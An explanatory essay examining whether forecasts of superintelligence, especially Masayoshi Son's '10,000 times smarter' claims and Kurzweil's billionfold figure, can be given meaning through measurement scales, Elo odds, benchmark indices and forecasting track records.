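# Whether quantitative forecasts of superintelligence far above human capability can be justified

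## What has been predicted about superintelligence, and in what numbers?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a higher standard than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term that usually means an AI able to match or outperform people across a broad range of tasks. Statisticians, inventors, investors and research groups have made predictions about superintelligence since the 1960s. Many of these predictions give a year, a probability or a multiple of human ability, such as "10,000 times smarter than humans". People disagree about whether today's evidence can support such numbers, and the answer may differ between a year and a multiple.

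In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could exceed ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation, and it improves as it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind "but qualitatively much more intelligent", according to Pablo and Leo's summary of Bostrom's definition in *Quality superintelligence*. It could do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom thought that any of these systems could eventually build the others.

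Multiples describe some of these forms better than others. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the book for an online reading group, uses the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would be only a little faster than one. For quality, the guide says it is "not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor".

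Effective compute is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, which treats that gain as if it were extra hardware. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each generation of AI systems improves the next, and does so better or faster than the generation before it.

### Four kinds of number

A date forecast predicts when AI will reach some stated level. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

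The same update includes a probability forecast, a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A forecast should give both a date and a probability, because a year alone doesn't show whether the forecaster is nearly certain or thinks the event is about as likely as not.

Other forecasts concern how fast progress will go, especially once machines reach the human level. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil predicted that the 21st century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade, which puts more than 99% of the century's progress after 2029, roughly when he expected machines to match human intelligence.

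Finally, a magnitude forecast is about how far AI will exceed people. The best-known example comes from Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese investment company SoftBank. In June 2024, he predicted that AI 10,000 times smarter than humans would be here in a decade (Robson, 2024).

A forecaster could have good evidence that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 and still have no grounds for saying whether it will exceed human capability by a little or by a factor of thousands. Public discussion often confuses when superintelligence will arrive with how capable it will be, partly because people who predict a multiple of human capability usually also predict a year.

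### Good's explosion and Kurzweil's billion

Most forecasts of how far superintelligence will exceed human ability build on an idea that the statistician I. J. Good set out in 1965 without giving any figures. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and those machines could do the same. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

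Good did not say how much better each generation would be than the last, so we cannot tell from his argument whether the sequence would level off not far above human ability or continue far beyond it. He did offer one ratio, reproduced by the quotation archive organism.earth. He thought the rate of electrical pulses in computers would probably come to exceed the brain's by a factor of "say a million". But he mentioned this while arguing that an ultraintelligent machine would still need to do a vast number of things in parallel, and he did not use it to estimate how intelligent the machine would be. Of the later machines, designed by other machines, he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

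Forty years later, Kurzweil did give a number. He predicted that the Singularity, his name for the point at which technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced humans to follow, would come in 2045. The nonbiological intelligence created that year would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today".

The research project AI Impacts reconstructed the arithmetic behind Kurzweil's factor of a billion in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the functions of one human brain would take about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and those of all living humans about 10²⁶. He expected the world to spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing from 2030, and a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. One year's spending would then buy 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the human total.

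Kurzweil's number is a ratio of computing capacity. Anyone can check its inputs, but the result is sensitive to them. Kurzweil mentioned that some estimates of the brain's capacity are a hundred times lower than his, and with those the billion becomes a hundred billion. He expected so much hardware because of what he called the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially and predictably even though individual projects do not. He compared this to a gas, whose overall behaviour physicists can predict even though they can't follow any single molecule. At the yearly doubling he cited, a billionfold gain takes thirty years. The reconstruction has a thousand dollars buying about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, a billionfold gain in about half that time. The forecast therefore depends on the doubling speeding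 up considerably.

AI Impacts raised a different objection. On Kurzweil's own figures, the new computing capacity produced each year would equal that of all human brains by the early 2030s, and it is unclear why that would not already count as a profound disruption, or why a billion marks the threshold. Machines have some advantages over people, such as accuracy and the ability to run at peak capacity all the time, but that doesn't mean a given machine is better overall. The billion figure also measures only hardware, which Kurzweil himself considered "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain.

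According to Penguin's description of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, people who connect their brains to AI will enhance their intelligence "a millionfold" by 2045. The date is unchanged, and the drop from a billion to a million is not necessarily a retreat, because the earlier figure compared one year's new machines with the whole of humanity, while the new one compares enhanced people with their former selves.

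### Masayoshi Son's multiples

Son has made more forecasts of how far superintelligence will exceed human capability than anyone else of comparable prominence, and his figures, comparisons and dates have all changed over time.

The series starts with a speech Son gave at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona on 27 February 2017, and journalists who covered it disagreed about the figure he gave. The Japan Times (2017) reported that Son expected a single computer chip to have the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000 within three decades. Futurism and Total Telecom (2017) gave the same figure, and Total Telecom added that Son compared it with an average human IQ of 100, a ratio of 100 to 1. But Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, wrote that a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human, which would mean an IQ of 100,000. Son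 very probably said 10,000, since three of the four accounts give that figure.

According to Total Telecom, Son based his prediction on a count of components. He put the number of neurons in a human brain at 30 billion, expected processors to have more transistors than that by 2018, and expected 30 times more in 30 years. It is unclear from the account how 30 times the components would produce 100 times the IQ. It is also unclear whether transistors and neurons are comparable.

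By October 2023, SoftBank's CEO, Masayoshi Son, no longer used IQ as his measure. He told a SoftBank conference that AGI would arrive in less than ten years and that AI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity by 2030, according to Taylor (2023), in *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish*. He based this on the claim that AI now learns, trains and draws inferences by itself, "just like human beings".

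The figure of 10,000 appeared again on 21 June 2024, this time as a multiple. According to Quartz, Son told SoftBank's shareholders that AGI was three to five years away and would be "one to 10 times" smarter than humans. ASI would follow within a decade and be 10,000 times smarter. Robson reported that the comparison was with humans in general, whereas Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, reported that it was with "even the most intelligent person on the planet". Son described ASI as different AI models communicating like the neurons in a brain. This is close to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, but it gives no more reason to predict a multiple of 10,000 than one of 1,000 or a million.

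In early June 2026, Son revised the date, telling CNBC that superintelligence was coming "in the next two years", Quartz (2026) reported. He also said that his ten-year estimate in 2024 had been deliberately conservative and that he had privately expected four years. He had thought a shorter public estimate would shock people, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *“超级智能”两年内到来？* (2026). Four years from mid-2024 and two years from mid-2026 both give mid-2028, so by his own account only his public forecast had changed.

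In 2026 Son gave essentially the same reason as Good. He said OpenAI engineers had told him that one AI model was designing a future one, and he argued that once models generate their successors, the result will be "exponentially smarter than all of us". OpenAI would not discuss unreleased models but pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex, whose early versions had helped its developers diagnose training runs and evaluate test results. That is some way short of a model designing its successor alone. Anthropic reserves the term recursive self-improvement for AI that can design its successor autonomously, and said at about the same time that it had not reached that point.

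Son also has a large financial stake in the outcome. 凤凰网科技 describes SoftBank as one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and The Next Web (2026) reported that later in June Son asked SoftBank's shareholders for another 10 or 15 years to pursue ASI. He could still be right, but these interests mean that his confidence should carry little weight by itself.

Son's latest figure is smaller. In a podcast by the investment firm Blackstone, apparently the interview that nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026) summarised on 13 October, the host reminded him of the 10,000 figure and asked whether the schedule had moved up. According to the Chinese version in 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, Son answered, without giving a date, that AI a thousand times smarter is beyond doubt, however you define it.

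| Forecast | How much smarter or more powerful | Than whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 1 billion times | All humans alive in 2005 | 2045 |
| Son, February 2017 | IQ of 10,000 | Average human, IQ of 100 | About 2047 |
| Son, October 2023 | 10 times | All of humanity | 2030 |
| Son, June 2024, on AGI | 1 to 10 times | Humans | 2027–2029 |
| Son, June 2024, on ASI | 10,000 times | Humans, or the most intelligent human | 2034 |
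| Son, June 2026 | "Exponentially" | "All of us" | 2028 |
| Son, October 2026 | 1,000 times | Humans | Not stated |

Son's figures are inconsistent if taken literally, which he surely did not intend. If intelligence added up across people the way weight does, ten times all of humanity would be about 80 billion times one person, and the 2023 forecast for 2030 would exceed the 2024 forecast for 2034 by a factor of eight million. A more charitable reading is that "10" stands for an AI somewhat beyond us and "10,000" for one so far beyond us that ordinary life has to change, which is how he contrasted AGI with ASI at the 2024 meeting. On that reading, the forecast is a serious one about a difference in kind, but it does not need the numbers. In his *CEO Message* (2026) to investors, he describes the era of ASI as one in which AI will "far surpass human intelligence", almost the phrase Good used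 in 1965.

### Forecasts with definitions attached

In *AI 2027* (2025), the AI Futures Project's best-known publication, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and tried to write a scenario concrete enough for others to judge later who had been right. They also distinguished their single most likely year for AGI, 2027 at the time of publication, from their median estimates, which were somewhat later. Son's public statements include nothing comparable.

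The group's current forecasts concern milestones defined by what a company would choose to do. AI reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher level, for example, roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Lifland and colleagues state odds, publish the model behind them and report when they change their minds. Before the November update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this milestone soonest in the group, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also warns that the update, which it wrote in a hurry, may contain modelling errors, though it thinks these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

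This kind of precision makes a forecast easier to check but does not make it true. A detailed model can be wrong in every parameter, and Son could turn out to be right about 2028. The meaning of "2027" is clear, so the dispute with the AI Futures Project is over evidence about whether past trends will continue and whether AI that does AI research will speed them up. Critics of Son's "10,000 times smarter" must first ask what there would be 10,000 times more of, because his "however you define it" leaves that open.

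## What could "10,000 times smarter" mean?

Saying that one thing is 10,000 times another requires a scale with equal units and a true zero. Many familiar scales lack one or both. The standard classification of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the theory of scales of measurement* (1946).

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Geologists, for example, rank minerals by which ones scratch others, but the ranks don't show how much harder one mineral is than the next. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps, but its zero is set by convention. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, where there is none of the quantity being measured. Length, weight, duration and counts all have ratio scales.

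Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives a test for whether a numerical claim is meaningful. The claim must stay true under every conversion of the numbers that the scale permits. The claim that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C fails this test, because the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F, a ratio of 1.36. In kelvins, which start from absolute zero, the ratio is 1.04. The claim that the gap from 10°C to 20°C equals the gap from 20°C to 30°C passes because it is true in all three units.

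Test scores have the same problem as Celsius. A score of 30 shows twice as much ability as a score of 15 only if zero means no ability, as the textbook *Introductory Statistics* points out. A zero rarely means that. If ten questions that everyone can answer are added to the test, the scores become 40 and 25, although neither person's ability has changed.

Length has a ratio scale because laying two rods end to end adds their lengths. Nobody knows how to add two abilities in a similar way, so the Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that ability can have an interval scale at best.

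Statisticians have criticised Stevens's system since he proposed it. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object in particular to its use as a guide for designing statistical software. Their objection doesn't justify describing one intelligence as a multiple of another, because an analyst's choice of methods doesn't make 20°C twice as hot as 10°C.

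### An IQ of 10,000

Son used IQ as his unit in 2017. To build an IQ scale, psychologists give a test to a large sample of people, rank the results and assign numbers so that they follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 15. An IQ of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above average, which about 2% of people exceed, and does not mean 30% more of anything. A table of Stevens's scales in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists standard scores, which include IQ, as interval measurements, but with a question mark.

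IQ gives a person's place among other people. On a bell curve, the highest-ranked of the eight billion people alive would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 10,000 lies (10,000 − 100) / 15 = 660 standard deviations above the average. The share of people that far out is one divided by a number with more than 94,000 digits, so a score of 10,000 doesn't describe anyone.

Son's ratio of 100 to 1 also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If psychologists had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, as the designers of some other tests have, the same imaginary score would be 66,500 and the ratio would be 133 to 1. The version that Pressman reported, 1,000 times the average IQ, has the same flaw.

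Standard deviations can still be useful far outside the human range if they can be converted to a physical unit. If men average 175 cm in height with a standard deviation of 7 cm, a building 48 metres tall is about 660 standard deviations above the average man. We can check this with a tape measure because height is measured in centimetres, but IQ has no comparable unit.

Son later explained his number differently, saying in Seoul in December 2025 that the human brain and a goldfish's differ by 10,000 times and that people will become the fish, according to AFP's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025). Weighing brains or counting neurons could produce a ratio of that kind. But the ratio would not show how much smarter one species is than another, since African elephants have about three times as many neurons as people and are not considered three times as smart.

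### Speed, copies and cost

Some properties of AI systems do have ratio scales, including a system's speed, the number of copies running and the cost of doing a task. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists processing speed and exact copying among the advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power.

Machines are probably already more than 10,000 times faster than humans on one such measure, reading speed. Today's language models can take in several books within seconds, according to the report. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs 400 minutes for a book of 100,000 words, so a model that takes two seconds is 12,000 times faster, though this doesn't imply that it is superintelligent.

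The computing cost of a fixed AI workload could soon fall by a factor of 10,000. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost $100,000 in less than seven years. Prices for reaching a fixed benchmark score have recently fallen faster, by an average of 13 times a year in one analysis they cite. At that rate, a 10,000-fold drop would take less than four years. Anyone with the invoices could check such a forecast, but it is only about doing the same work at a lower price.

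More computing can also produce new abilities, since a system that can make a million attempts will sometimes find an answer that one attempt misses. No one knows how much capability a given increase in computing adds. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which would make it 10,000 times larger in four years. Over that time, capability would rise by four steps if each step needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, or 10,000-fold if it grows in proportion to effective compute. They say the truth could be either of these or anything in between.

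### Elo ratings and the odds of success

Competitive games offer a unit closer to ability. Arpad Elo devised a rating system for chess in which the gap between two players' ratings, d, determines the odds that the higher-rated player wins:

odds of winning = 10^(d/400)

In the Elo rating system, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, with draws counted as half a win. Odds of 10,000 to 1 therefore require a gap of 400 × log₁₀(10,000) = 1,600 points. Unlike the odds, the ratings can't be read as ratios. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a player rated 1600 isn't twice as strong as one rated 800, because the starting point of the scale is a convention.

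Defining "10,000 times better" by the odds of winning gives it an exact meaning, but one that depends on what counts as a game. Suppose one player beats another in 60% of games, which is odds of 1.5 to 1 and a gap of 70 Elo points. If each match of 101 games is counted as a single game instead, the stronger player wins about 98% of the time. The odds rise to about 47 to 1 and the gap to about 670 points, though neither player has improved. In noughts and crosses, a careful player can always draw, so no opponent can build a lasting rating lead over them.

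The figure also depends on which other players are included. Testers would need tens of thousands of games to see a few upsets at 10,000 to 1, so they estimate such gaps through a chain of players of intermediate strength. This method works only if a single number can represent playing strength. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can match all three results.

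The same arithmetic applies to test questions instead of opponents. In the Rasch model, the simplest statistical model of a test, the ratio between two test-takers' odds of success is the same for every question. If real tasks fitted this model, an AI could have 10,000 times a person's odds of success on all of them. On a task where the person succeeds half the time, the AI would fail about once in 10,000 attempts. On a task where the person succeeds once in a million attempts, the AI would succeed about 1% of the time. An AI could therefore be 10,000 times better in this sense and still fail at nearly all the problems that are hardest for us.

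### Universal intelligence

Chess ratings cover only chess. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed one number for performance in general. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and express this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, which could be a program or a person. An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a puzzle. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

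The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess, which carries little weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher. This fits the idea that intelligence is general, but the weighting is controversial. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the rest determines almost the entire score.

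Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because finding K(μ) requires knowing which short programs produce a description of μ, and no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a computable substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and they acknowledge that turning the measure into a practical test is not straightforward.

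The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, or technically the reference machine. The choice has little effect on K itself, because a translation program of fixed length converts one language into another. But K appears in an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much the choice of weights can matter. They gave a very large weight to an environment that gives no further reward to any agent that departs from one chosen pattern of behaviour. Weights like these can bring the score of any pattern of behaviour that a computer can follow as close to the maximum as we like. They can also bring the score of AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score under the original weights, as close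 as we like to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, the measure would limit how many times as intelligent as a person an AI could be. The weights add up to at most 1, and the score cannot exceed 1 either. If a person scored 0.1, nothing could be more than ten times as intelligent. An AI could be 10,000 times as intelligent only if people scored 0.0001 or less. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score to explain the idea of a continuum of intelligence and say they do not mean it literally.

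### One scale for many benchmarks

In practice, researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles the item-response statistics used in educational testing. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

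score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

If models A and B have both taken an easy benchmark, and B and C have both taken a hard one, B's results make it possible to place A and C on the same scale. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them.

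The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. If we add 500 to every capability and every difficulty, it predicts exactly the same scores, so the data cannot be used to determine where zero is. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark. The public index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes GPT-5 1.15 times Claude. On the paper's scale, the ratio is between 1.3 and 1.5, depending on the version of Claude. Neither ratio means anything, and Epoch AI warns that absolute ECI values are "meaningless by themselves".

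Differences are more informative. Ho and colleagues suggest counting in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", by which one version of o1-mini is half a jump better than GPT-4. Later results could confirm or refute a forecast of an AI five jumps beyond GPT-5. Ten thousand jumps would take about 19,000 years at the measured pace, so Son can't have this unit in mind. Ho and colleagues also concede that it is hard to say which tasks a system two jumps ahead could do.

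Even the equality of the steps is partly an assumption. Epoch AI says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but each benchmark has its own slope, so the same difference in capability changes the odds of success more on some benchmarks than on others. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that in models of this type, the equal units come from the formula the statistician assumed, not from the data. Capability also isn't really one number, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Claude models do better than the method predicts on a coding benchmark, and several do worse than it predicts on a benchmark that involves images.

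Time horizons, which measure the length of tasks an AI can complete, have a true zero. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) says they tie a unitless ability score to a quantity people can interpret.

### Superintelligence measured in human gaps

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence in a way that doesn't require a zero point on a scale of intelligence. It makes "much better than the best humans" precise by using the gap between the median professional and the best human at a task. An ASI must exceed the best human by some multiple of that gap.

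This is a ratio between two differences, which an interval scale permits because moving the zero changes neither difference. A good test of ability could therefore, in principle, supply everything the definition requires, whereas "10,000 times smarter" requires a zero that nobody has found.

Measuring an AI's ability in gaps between the median and best human requires the gaps to be equal units, which is a strong assumption. For example, the AI Futures Model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the median researcher's research taste, or skill at choosing which experiments and directions are worth pursuing. Suppose that researcher is the best human and an AI is two gaps higher. If gaps add, each is worth 2.7, and the AI has 3.7 + 5.4 = 9.1 times the median researcher's taste, or about 2.5 times the best researcher's. If gaps multiply, each is a factor of 3.7, and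 the AI has about 51 times the median researcher's taste, or 14 times the best researcher's.

Whether the gaps multiply or add matters more the further a forecast goes beyond the best human researcher. Reaching 10,000 times that researcher's taste takes about seven gaps if they multiply and about 13,700 if they add. The model multiplies them, at least near the human range. Studies of human researchers could test whether this is right within the human range, but not several gaps beyond it.

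The human gap is also hard to measure. Examiners cannot put the same question to the same person a thousand times, because the person remembers it, so they never observe the person's probability of success directly. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore treats human test scores as safe only for ranking people, not for measuring how far apart they are. Researchers can put the same question to an AI model a thousand times, with a fresh start each time, and then check whether one ability number per model and one difficulty number per question account for the results. This lets them test for equal units among AI systems, but the definition takes its unit from people.

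Then someone has to measure the AI. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard can only distinguish abilities near that level. If a system answers every question correctly, its score shows only that its ability is above that level. To measure an AI two gaps above the best human, we need tasks that the best human fails but whose results people can still verify. Such tasks include writing proofs that a computer can check, making programs run faster, predicting events whose outcomes can be checked later, and playing games against other AI systems. Such tasks are much harder to find for political judgement or running a company, and an ASI would have to excel at those too.

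### Ten thousand experts, or one AI that no team can match

"10,000 times smarter than a human" could describe 10,000 copies of an AI that are each as good as a human expert in every field, or a single AI that solves problems no team of experts can solve.

Ten thousand copies of an expert-level AI fit the number in "10,000 times smarter" because together they do the work of 10,000 experts. If they run at ten times human speed, they do the work of 100,000. But no copy has ideas beyond an expert's reach. If a field has been stuck for decades because everyone in it lacks the right idea, adding more people of the same ability may not help.

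Groups routinely do what none of their members could do alone, and AI copies can share what they learn far more completely than human colleagues can. Genewein and colleagues count a collective as a single ASI, but only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They place a system that matches human experts in every field, but doesn't exceed them, between AGI and ASI. By their standard for ASI, 10,000 copies running at human speed would fall short unless they worked together much better than people do.

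A single AI that could solve problems no human team can solve would be smarter than people, but "10,000 times" wouldn't describe its advantage. People never succeed on those problems, so no finite multiple can compare its success rate with theirs. On easier problems, it may be only slightly better than an expert.

We could try to give the number a meaning by measuring how much expert labour it would take to match the AI. If 100 experts needed 50 years to do what the AI does in six months, that would be 5,000 years of work against half a year, a ratio of 10,000. This unit works for both systems, but only on problems that people would eventually solve. It also requires a reliable estimate of how long people would take, which is hard to get when the work would take decades.

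Son's descriptions support both readings. His 2024 comparison with the neurons in a brain suggests a collective, while his goldfish comparison suggests the single AI, since 10,000 goldfish together cannot do what one person can. The goldfish comparison is probably the better guide because Son used it to explain the number itself. But if he means a gap like the one between people and goldfish, 10,000 copies of an expert would not satisfy his claim, and the single AI would satisfy it without being 10,000 times better than people on any measure.

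### Multiples that someone could check

A forecaster who wants to keep the figure of 10,000 could predict that a fixed set of office tasks will cost one ten-thousandth of today's price by 2034, or that an AI will finish in one working day what takes an expert 10,000 working days, about 40 years. Another option is to predict that an AI will be rated 1,600 Elo points above the best human in a named game. Kurzweil's billion is also a forecast of this kind if we read it as a claim about computing hardware. Each of these forecasts could turn out true or false, but even a true one would not show that a system was superintelligent.

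Forecasts measured in human gaps come closer to what people mean by intelligence. They can be checked where someone has published the test, measured the human gap and found problems hard enough for the AI, which is currently possible for a limited range of tasks. Forecasts in ECI points can also be checked, but the ECI compares AI models with one another and includes people only if people take the same tests.

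There is no way to check whether an AI has an IQ of 10,000. Multiples of universal intelligence can't be checked either, because nobody can compute the score. Son claimed more recently that AI a thousand times smarter is beyond doubt, however you define it. That is false as worded, because some definitions have a maximum score. If people score 50% on a test, no machine can score more than twice as much. Son didn't define "10,000 times smarter", so no result in 2034 could show whether he was right.

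## What would justify a number for something that has never existed?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability that by 2034 an AI will finish in one working day what takes an expert 10,000 working days. In 2034 we will be able to check whether such an AI exists, but not whether 30% was reasonable, because either outcome is compatible with it. To judge the figure today, we have to examine the basis for it, which can't be a past frequency because superintelligence has never existed.

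The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a closely related kind of number, the probability that AI will cause human extinction, has no adequate support. They were not writing about how capable AI will become.

### Frequencies, theories and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to those who disagree, so the forecaster must be able to explain it. They say a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic: past frequencies, a reliable theory, or personal judgement.

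Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have accidents. Statisticians call this group of similar drivers a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some intuition, but for cars the choice might change the answer by only 20%. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't use any of these to estimate how likely we are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

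A good theory can make up for the lack of past cases. Researchers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often very large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some models assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, an assumption Narayanan and Kapoor consider far more tenuous than anything in the asteroid calculation.

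Without frequencies or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. Sceptics argue that judgement also needs frequencies or a theory behind it, and only lets forecasters leave them unexplained. They point to a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster at 0.38%. There is still no standard method for calculating such a probability, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

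Agreement among forecasters would not be enough to justify a number either. In one large survey, AI researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment ranged from 0% to 100%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models presumably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

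Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is not enough to justify a forecast that the forecaster can't explain. Skill at predicting elections, for example, would not make us believe an unexplained forecast that aliens will land next year. They also argue that track records hardly reveal errors about rare events. Suppose two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G reports it unless it is below 1%, in which case G says 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the two forecasters answer different questions, it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that F outscores G on the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule. With the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, it would take about a trillion.

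These figures are higher than necessary. If F and G answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%, and the luck they share cancels out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule. But nobody can set 100,000 questions about AI catastrophes and wait for the answers, so the conclusion still holds for extinction risk.

### From extinction to capability

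Date forecasts mostly avoid the problem with rare events, because their probabilities are seldom tiny. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 50 events and those probabilities are accurate, about 35 of the events should happen. If the true rate is 50%, only about 25 will, and chance alone rarely produces so large a gap. This assumes the events are unrelated. The answers to questions about AI tend to be correlated, since one year of fast progress resolves many of them the same way, so it would take more than 50 such questions to detect the same error.

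Past forecasts of when AI would reach various benchmark scores are also relevant, because many of the outcomes are now known. Narayanan and Kapoor call such milestone forecasts "more achievable and meaningful" than forecasts of existential risk, and they accept that skill on past milestones is evidence of skill on future ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that technical capabilities are more predictable than social effects. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years up to 2026. They describe its predictions about the technology as "eerily accurate", but say that those about society did not even get the direction right overall.

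Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint about capability forecasts is that the outcomes are ambiguous. Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters, gave a 96% chance that machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040, as measured by graduate-level exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but thought that exam results were too weak a guide to real work for the forecast to matter much to policy.

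A date forecast for superintelligence falls between a benchmark forecast and an extinction forecast in how well it can be justified. Such forecasts have a partial track record, but it mostly covers particular tasks, and superintelligence has to cover virtually all of them. Forecasts of magnitude are much harder to justify, because nobody has ever checked a prediction of how far a generally capable AI exceeds people, and there is no tested theory for calculating the multiple. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore applies almost fully to a forecast of "10,000 times smarter", but only partly to a forecast of "by 2028".

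Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for public justification applies to both kinds of forecast when a government uses them to restrict people. It doesn't apply to a company deciding how many chips to buy, and they say forecasts may help private decision-makers.

### What forecasters reply

One reply is that we can't avoid assuming some probability. The AI Futures Project gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. That person could estimate a 10% chance that AGI will arrive before they graduate. If they instead ignore AGI as too speculative, they are in effect assuming it is far away.

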